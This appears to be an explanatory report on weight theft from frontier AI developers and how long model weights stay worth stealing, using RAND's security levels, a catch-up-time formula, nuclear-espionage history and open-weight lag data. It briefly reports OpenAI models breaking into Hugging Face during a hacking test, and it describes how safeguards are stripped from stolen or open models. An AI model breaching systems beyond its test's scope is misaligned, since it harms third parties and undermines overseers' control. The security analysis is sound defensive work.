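# How long AI model weights need to stay secret

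## What model weights are and what a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Each one sets the strength of a connection between two nodes, and the weights and the code to run them together make up the AI model. The companies that build the most capable models keep their weights secret, partly to protect their business and partly because anyone who has the weights also has the model's dangerous abilities. Other companies release the weights of comparable models for free, usually some months later. How long a set of weights must stay secret therefore depends a good deal on what others can already do without it.

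Training starts from weights that are close to random. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words of text. Engineers don't pick the final values, and nobody can identify a skill by looking at a single weight. The model's skills depend on the whole set of weights, so a thief needs all or nearly all of the file.

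In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, said that the weights of leading models take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) of storage, and it expected that figure to grow. A model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, or half a terabyte if the developer rounds each weight to four bits. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive and take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

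The size of the weights still helps the defender somewhat, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or cut off than the theft of a password list. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists size as one of the defender's two advantages. (Exfiltration means copying data, here weights, out of the systems that should hold it.) The other is that a machine serving a language model does predictable work and sends out mostly text. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an enormous number of calls to the model every day, so stolen data can be hidden in the legitimate traffic.

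### Copying instead of training

RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The money pays for computing time, data and a long series of experiments with training methods, and the weights contain the results of all of it.

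This is RAND's main reason for singling out the weights from the other things an AI company might guard. Rebuilding the model takes every one of those ingredients, but a thief who has copied the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND put the price of the computing power at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words). At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending as much as GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

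Copies of the weights also sit in many places. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips, training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, while serving customers requires rented chips, shared data centres and sites in many regions. All of these places use the same unchanged file to answer millions of requests.

### Open-weight models, closed models and the frontier

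Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as a chatbot or a programming interface. Some companies offer an intermediate level of access, letting customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, since most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data.

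The frontier is the highest level of capability any model has reached by a given date. It rises as better models appear, so a model can be at the frontier in spring and behind it by autumn without any change to its weights.

### What the thief can do, and what he still lacks

To prevent misuse, the developer of a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts and shut them down. Once the weights run on somebody else's machines, only the trained refusals remain, and those can be removed. Bengio and colleagues describe how people remove safeguards from open-weight models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples, undoing the earlier safety training, or deleting the parts of the code that block harmful uses. They expect stolen weights to carry similar risks, except that the thief would be removing safeguards from the most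 capable models and would have no reputation, licence or customers to lose.

A thief can also retrain the model for another purpose, or study it. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may already be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and a stolen copy would match the live service much more closely than a similar model does. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. A hosting site can take the file down, but that doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

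A thief first needs chips to run the model. A two-terabyte model needs 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A well-funded criminal group could get that many, and a state could do so easily. Serving millions of customers takes data centres. A shortage of chips therefore limits a thief who wants to sell access to the model far more than one who wants to use it for a few targeted attacks.

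The thief also lacks the surrounding software, such as the tools that let a model search the web, run programs or work for hours on one task. Competent engineers can rebuild much of this, and sometimes it leaks separately. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

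A thief who steals a model's weights gets one version of the model, without the training data, the unpublished methods or the people who would produce its successor. To keep up with the developer, he has to steal again or learn to build models himself.

### Weights, access and insights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model permanently, and the developer can't see what the thief does with it. News reports tend to confuse this loss with two different ones.

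A thief who steals access can use a model that still runs on the developer's machines, until somebody notices and cuts him off. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) reported that unauthorised users appear to have gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from public release because of its skill at hacking. Someone with access can also copy a model's abilities without the weights file. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). Distillation fits better among the ways of catching up than among the ways to steal weights, where RAND lists it, because the copier ends up with different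 weights and usually a weaker model.

Algorithmic insights are the unpublished techniques and know-how used to build models. They can be written in a notebook or explained in a conversation. Because they help with the next model as well as the present one, they may lose value at a different rate than the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its 2024 study, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribing staff to carrying out armed break-ins. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at each level should withstand. Later work on the subject widely uses this scale.

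| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes | Independent layers of defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers firing at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, and strong groups on low-priority jobs | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Two |
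| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions on routine operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that can mount over 100 such operations a year | Four |
| SL5 | The same institutions on their top priorities | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Eight |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, but SL5 requires only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.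 The upper levels are best read as informed guesses, since the attacker's methods are mostly secret.

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have since committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment.

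### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. RAND had earlier pointed to one definite leak and one arguable leak of models that ranked among the best of their day: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both findings can be true because nobody had to break in to get these models. Meta had been sending its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with early customers.

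The many incidents of 2026 have not changed the finding. The Mythos affair concerned access. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The damage described in ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* was to internal datasets and service credentials. Two court cases concern other kinds of secret. In August, a judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

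By the start of November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, had a page titled *numbat* offering what the user said were the weights of an unreleased Anthropic model, saved partway through training and 7.72 terabytes in size. The only evidence of their origin is the uploader's own account, and the page lists only the first of 772 pieces. That is too little evidence to confirm a theft or to infer the size of Anthropic's real models.

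The lack of publicly reported thefts is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. RAND noted that the most persistent attackers typically stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A criminal might reveal a theft by selling or posting the weights, but an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep it secret.

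### How long is long enough

Each model's weights are a unique set of numbers, but they are worth stealing for the model's abilities, which other developers can reproduce with different numbers. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Within a year, a free model may therefore match one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A diplomatic cable, by contrast, may need to stay secret for decades, because the people it names may still be alive and nobody outside the foreign ministry will independently write and publish the same cable.

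According to RAND's study, guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. Roughly the same should hold once someone else has published an equally capable model. The confidentiality horizon is the age of a model beyond which stealing its weights no longer adds noticeably to a given harm. One model can have different horizons for different harms. Theft stops hurting the developer's sales roughly when customers can get equal quality for free. It may stop helping hackers sooner, if defenders have already used the same capabilities to find and fix vulnerabilities.

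Deciding what counts as "noticeably" also takes judgement. Policymakers face a similar problem with open-weight releases, and one approach is to assess how much risk a new model adds to the risk from existing models. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a substantial one. The same could be true of a series of thefts that each seemed too late to matter.

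## How to work out how long a model's secrecy matters

To estimate what a thief gains, call the month in which the developer finishes training the model month 0 and count everything from there. The calculation uses three numbers:

- D, the catch-up time, is the number of months until a given actor could have equal capability without stealing it. The actor might train a model, distil one, or wait for somebody to release one.
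- H, the adaptation time, is the number of months until defenders have blunted the harm that this capability could do.
- a is the model's age in months when the thief has a copy running.

The thief has the capability from month a, and would have had it from month D anyway. The theft therefore gives him a lead, in months, of

max(0, D − a)

The "max" means that a thief who arrives after month D gains nothing, rather than a negative amount.

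The count starts when the model is finished because the file can be stolen from that day, even if the developer hasn't released the model. Measuring from one model's release to another's leaves out the time the developer spent testing before release, so it understates D. Similarly, a depends on when the thief runs the copy, not when he takes it. If he copies the file in month 2 and needs three months to find enough chips, a is 5. If he has only an encrypted recording, he may spend nearly all of a waiting for a machine that can break the encryption.

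### Adding the defenders

D alone is not enough, because a dangerous capability can become less dangerous as defenders adapt to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a capability. Defenders assume that some people have the capability and try to make it less harmful.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier models an "adaptation buffer". People can prepare during this time because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Her examples of preparation include building the best models' hacking skills into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

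Theft shortens the buffer from D months to a months. How much that matters for a particular harm depends on H:

- If defenders finish before the thief's copy is running, the theft adds nothing.
- If they finish after month a but before month D, the theft exposes people to the harm for H − a months, and without it they would have avoided the harm altogether.
- If they finish after month D, people were going to be exposed from month D anyway, and the theft adds the D − a months before that.

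All three cases reduce to max(0, min(D, H) − a). The confidentiality horizon is therefore the smaller of D and H, which is D for a harm that defenders can't blunt, because H is then effectively infinite. The horizon is also an input to Mosca's inequality, the rule of thumb cryptographers use to decide how soon they must replace their encryption.

A single date for H is a simplification. Some organisations install a fix within days and others never do, so somebody has to decide how much protection is enough. Defenders can also start work before month 0. Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly forecast a capability, and she thought this had already happened for models that help novices create known pathogens. She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents, which raises D, and by forecasting capabilities earlier, which lets defenders start sooner.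 She warns that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if operators of critical infrastructure find it very hard to overhaul their security.

### Different thieves have different catch-up times

A criminal group that can't train a leading model has to wait for an open-weight release, so its D is the date of the first free model that is good enough. A state may have capable laboratories, so its D is the date of that free model or the date its own laboratories succeed, whichever comes first. Suppose those laboratories would match the model in month 6 and a free download would match it in month 9. A copy running in month 8 then gives the criminals the capability a month early but gives the state nothing it wouldn't already have. If developers stopped publishing their best weights, the criminals' D would be much later, but the state's would still be month 6.

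D also depends on the capability. A free model might match a closed one at programming well before it does at biology, and only the skill relevant to a given harm counts. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. D concerns a fixed level. The cost of reaching such a level falls quickly once somebody has reached it, and Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

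### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a developer finishes a model in month 0 and releases it as a paid service in month 3. In month 9 another company publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download, so D is 9 for a criminal. This fits Bengio and colleagues' estimate that the best closed models have a lead of under a year.

In this example, an insider has a copy of the weights running in month 1, an outside intruder has one running in month 8, and someone who recorded an encrypted transfer of the weights decrypts it in month 60. The table gives the lead each of them gains when D is 9, 18 and 36 months.

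| Thief | Copy running (a) | Lead if D = 9 | Lead if D = 18 | Lead if D = 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider | Month 1 | 8 months | 17 months | 35 months |
| Intruder | Month 8 | 1 month | 10 months | 28 months |
| Recording decrypted later | Month 60 | None | None | None |

Raising D from 9 to 18 months adds nine months to both the insider's lead and the intruder's, which roughly doubles the insider's lead but makes the intruder's ten times as long. So if a company is unsure whether its own lead is nine months or eighteen, its estimate of the damage from late thefts is the most likely to be badly wrong. The recording provides no lead unless D is over five years.

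The release date affects what the lead consists of, although it doesn't appear in the formula. In months 1 and 2, the insider has a model that no customer can use. From month 3, anyone can pay for access, but the stolen copy lets the insider use the model without the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

If the harm is hacking, and by month 6 defenders have fixed most of the weaknesses the model can find, the horizon is 6 months in every column. The insider's copy adds 5 months of danger and the intruder's adds none, even if rivals take three years to catch up. If the fixes take until month 24 instead, the horizon is 9, 18 or 24 months, depending on D.

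### A value that fades

Under the formula, a copy is worth having until month D and worthless from then on, but real weights probably lose their value more gradually. A simple alternative is to assume that the value halves every six months, so that weights aged a months keep 2^(−a/6) of their original value. The insider's copy then keeps 89% of its value and the intruder's 40%. Weights keep 25% after a year, about 6% after two years, and about 0.1% after five years, which is ten halvings.

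The six-month rate follows from an estimate in Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reasons that stealing weights saves the thief the cost of training an equivalent model. For a model at the level of GPT-4, he estimates that this cost falls by about a factor of four per year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips, which means it halves about every six months. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $200,000 to reproduce five years later.

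Ord was describing a future in which training runs stop growing at around GPT-4's size. If they keep growing, each new model costs more to train, so stealing the newest one saves a thief more than stealing the newest one did a year earlier. The savings from stealing any one model still fall just as fast, because they depend on the cost of reaching that model's level again.

Training cost is a poor guide to the weights' value once an equivalent model is available for free. Under the halving rule, the weights in the example are still worth 35% of their original value at month 9, but a criminal can already download an equally good model for free. The rule suits cases where nobody publishes an equivalent and the thief's alternative is to train one.

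It also suits cases where nobody knows D in advance, which is the usual situation before the fact. Suppose that the chance of somebody matching the model is the same every month, and that there is an even chance of it happening within the first six months. D then averages 6/ln 2, or about 8.7 months, and the thief's expected lead is

8.7 × 2^(−a/6) months

The expected lead also halves every six months. It is 7.7 months for the insider, 3.4 months for the intruder, and six hours for the recording decrypted after five years. The intruder's lead is much longer than the one month in the table because rivals might turn out to be slow. A constant monthly chance of a match is probably unrealistic, though. The chance should rise as rivals make progress, so the value would fall slowly at first and faster later.

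### What the formula leaves out

How much a thief can do with stolen weights depends on how many copies of the model they can run, as well as how many months their lead lasts. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. A criminal with one server might run a single copy, and so get eight copy-months of work from an eight-month lead. A state that runs a thousand copies would get a thousand copy-months in one month, so it may gain far more than the criminal even if it steals the weights later.

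Running costs matter more if developers improve their models by having them compute for longer on each task. Ord considers a case where computing per task rises a hundredfold. The same chips could then handle only 1% as many tasks, and a thief using the model as widely as its owner would spend much more on running it than he had saved on training.

The formula also treats each theft as a single event. Suppose the developer finishes a new model every six months, a thief uses an insider to get each one running a month later, and D is 9. The first theft gives the thief a lead from month 1 to month 9, and the second from month 7 to month 15. Because the leads overlap, he never falls back to the level he could have reached without stealing as long as the insider keeps his access. In this case, the horizon of any one model matters less than how long the company takes to find the insider.

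Some harms outlast the thief's lead. If a thief uses his copy in month 2 to break into a power company and leaves himself a hidden way back in, he may still have that access long after month 9. For such harms, a week's lead may be nearly as bad as eight months, so the horizon can help decide whether a theft matters but not how much. The formula also leaves out residual value, which is what old weights are still worth to a thief after their capability has become freely available.

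### How long other technical secrets lasted

Industrial secrets are a natural comparison, since companies also guard them against rivals working on the same problems. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their information reached competitors. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months and had details of how a new product or process worked within about a year.

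Rivals who know how a product works still need time to make it. In an earlier study of 48 product innovations, Mansfield and his co-authors found that rivals had imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to spread between American firms, and reports a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The information leaked in about a year, but putting it to use took several more.

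Algorithmic insights look much like Mansfield's secrets, because a rival who learns a training technique still has to build a model with it. A thief who has the weights skips the years of imitation. Legitimate rivals in AI also seem to imitate faster than manufacturers did in Mansfield's day, if they can match a leading model in under a year.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a state using stolen secrets to acquire a technology. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed American designs to Moscow, as did several others. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about 49 months after the first American test.

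Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project are fairly close. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least 18 months in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). The Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, said "two or three years" in an interview for Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*. The historian David Holloway believes the spies saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

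These are all estimates. The committee wrote decades before Russian records opened, and it supported its figure by asking how much faster the American project would have gone with the same information. Khariton's estimate deserves some weight because he had little reason to exaggerate the spies' contribution. He was annoyed at former KGB officers who claimed credit for the later hydrogen bomb. His team also tested a bomb of its own design two years after testing the copy of the American one. That fits a saving of about two years, although the copying may have delayed work on the team's own design.

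In the formula, a was 49 months. If espionage saved between 18 and 36 months, D would have been between 67 and 85 months, so the spies saved the Soviet Union roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the time it would have needed alone. By comparison, the insider in the worked example saves eight months out of nine.

The difference is mostly due to the work the Soviet Union still had to do after the theft. Detailed sketches reached Khariton before the first American test, but his team had to repeat all the calculations, partly to check that the sketches weren't disinformation. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway said that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, many of them in mining.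 According to Khariton, 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, so one shipment of material was worth a good part of what the spies achieved.

A thief can check that stolen model weights are genuine by running them, without first building an industry as a nuclear weapons program must. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The thief's equivalent bottleneck is chips, but running a model takes far fewer of them than training it. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how easily others can catch up. The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan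 Project did. In AI, later developers can usually match earlier results for much less money.

### Guessing the catch-up time

The lesson that carries over best from the Soviet case is that people estimated D badly. Gordin collects American forecasts that range from two years to never, and nearly all of them were too long. Within three months in 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave estimates of seven to ten years, five to twenty years, and fifteen to twenty years. In September 1948, eleven months before the Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one.

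People with the most access to secret information tended to give the longest estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. Groves knew that his side controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he judged that the war-damaged Soviet economy couldn't manage the industrial work. These obstacles did slow the Soviet project, but he didn't account for how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them. An AI company's staff could make the same mistake, because they know how hard their model was to build but may not know how much a rival is prepared to spend.

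Gordin also found that forecasters rarely specified what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and people kept repeating it as the years passed, so the predicted date kept moving later. An estimate of D needs a named capability, a named actor and a fixed starting month. Even then, it can suddenly become wrong. Toner mentions that somebody might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end D for that skill on the day the technique spread.

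### The half-life of secrets

"Half-life" already has a different meaning in discussions of secrecy. In Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, the law professor Peter Swire argued in 2015 that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more were coming out much sooner. He blamed cheap computing and the internet, changes in how agencies collect intelligence, and the attitudes of technical staff. Nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies considered Edward Snowden, who leaked their files, a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that over 90% of its employees would.

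Swire's half-life measures how long a secret stays secret, so his argument is about the value of a and not about the halving rule, which measures how long weights stay worth stealing. Some of his reasons also apply to AI companies, which recruit from the same workforce and keep their weights on networked machines. If those conditions lead to earlier theft, a falls and the thief's lead grows.

But weights need to stay secret for much less time than the secrets Swire had in mind. US agencies must normally declassify documents after 25 years. Suppose, for illustration, that any secret has an even chance of getting out within two years and that the risk stays constant. A government would then have less than a 0.02% chance of keeping a secret for 25 years. An AI company would have a 77% chance of keeping its weights secret for nine months, 59% for eighteen months and 35% for three years.

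## How many months other models trail the best closed ones

Researchers can only guess a model's catch-up time until another model matches it, so they measure a similar quantity, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. They take the best open-weight model at the time, find the first closed model that scored as high on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), and count the time between the two release dates. Between October 2025 and December 2026, the results ranged from two to ten months.

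### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. In October 2025, Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a gap of four months and 8 points for January to May 2026.

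By 1 September the gap on the same index was five points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, an evaluator. METR measures how long a task (in hours of human work) a model can complete half the time, and a 4.4-month lag means that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

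*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026. It used an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures for earlier flagship releases include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

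In June, Dborin (2026) projected in *Prediction* that the lag on another Artificial Analysis index would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if it kept shrinking at a constant rate. Dborin doubted this forecast because the average lag across 18 of the firm's benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

Government testers found a longer lag than the indexes did. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, and Opus 4.7 was only two months old.

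### Hacking skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking weak cryptography. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

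AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track of a long job. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, links the longer lag on the network to the idea that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones.

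Like AISI, CAISI placed GLM-5.2's hacking skill at the level of Opus 4.6. The two bodies then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before its weights came out in July. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, which is an input that uses the flaw to break in. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

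On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The network has no defenders watching for intruders, so this shows only that the model can attack small, weakly protected systems.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the next open-weight leader, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on an Epoch index of hacking benchmarks.

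| Date | Measurement | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General index (Edwards and Emberson) | 4 months |
| May 2026 | 17 separate benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability (CAISI) | 6 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking tasks and networks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
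| October 2026 | Hacking index (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General index (Raschka) | 3 months, or 6 for the best US model |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the difference comes from leaked tests. Training text from the internet may include a public benchmark's questions and answers, which raises a model's score without making it more capable. Of the 17 benchmarks in the table, nine are public and eight are private. For each benchmark, the lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given score, measured at scores usually five percentage points apart. Across about 110 such comparisons, the lag is 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

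CAISI saw the same pattern in a single model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%.

The 8-to-10-month figure may be somewhat too long. Some of the private tests are not fully private, which seems to have favoured closed developers. Testers who want to protect their questions also run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the models' scores. Private tests are still probably the better guide to D, since a hacker's targets aren't in any benchmark either.

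An average over many skills can also hide a long lag in one of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The lag can differ between finding software flaws and exploiting them. Two security firms found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But in CAISI's testing on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

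Old benchmarks can't measure the lag once every good model gets nearly everything right. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, so those problems can't show how far apart the two models are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

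Small errors in a score can also change the measured lag by months. OpenAI's o3, which customers could use from April 2025, scores 147.3 in the data that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B reached 145.8 that July, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 the following January. The 1.5-point gap between Qwen and o3 is well within the margin of error, but the lag is three months if Qwen counts as a match and nine months if it doesn't.

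### Looking back and looking forward

The lags in the table are all measured backward from the present, to when closed models were as good as open-weight models are now. D is the time from when a closed model is finished until another model first matches it, so it is measured forward.

The time open-weight models need to make up a gap in scores can differ a good deal from the backward-looking lag. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the general index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, open-weight models would need about seven months to make up the 8 points by which they trailed in spring 2026, although the backward-looking lag was only four months. They would need just over four months to make up the 5-point gap of 1 September.

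Backward-looking figures also leave out every gap that is still open. On 3 December no open-weight model had matched Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. That gap can't affect the average lag until an open-weight model closes it, so a capability that rivals find very hard to copy would be missing from the averages until one of them copied it.

### Models that only their developer can use

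The published lags also start too late for D, which runs from a model's completion rather than its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The released version may have differed from the announced one, but a lag that starts in April leaves out nearly four months in which OpenAI already had a similar model.

Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The calculation therefore leaves out any model that stays private or, like Mythos Preview, goes only to selected customers.

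D can be estimated as the published lag plus the time the developer held the model before release. If companies hold models for one to four months, published lags of two to ten months give a D of roughly 3 to 14 months. The lower end applies to general ability on public tests, and the upper end to skills on private tests when the delay before release is long. The nine months used in the earlier worked example is a reasonable middle value.

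But a thief who steals weights very early may get an unfinished model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The early weights would have had a shorter D, because rivals had less to match.

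### The Mythos jump

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best available test of how the lag changes after a sudden jump. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, was about three months ahead.

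The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. In curl, which is heavily checked free software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

In July AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. The trend roughly suggests that, without the jump, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with open-weight models following 4 to 7 months later, between March and June 2027. That would make D at least 11 to 14 months for this capability.

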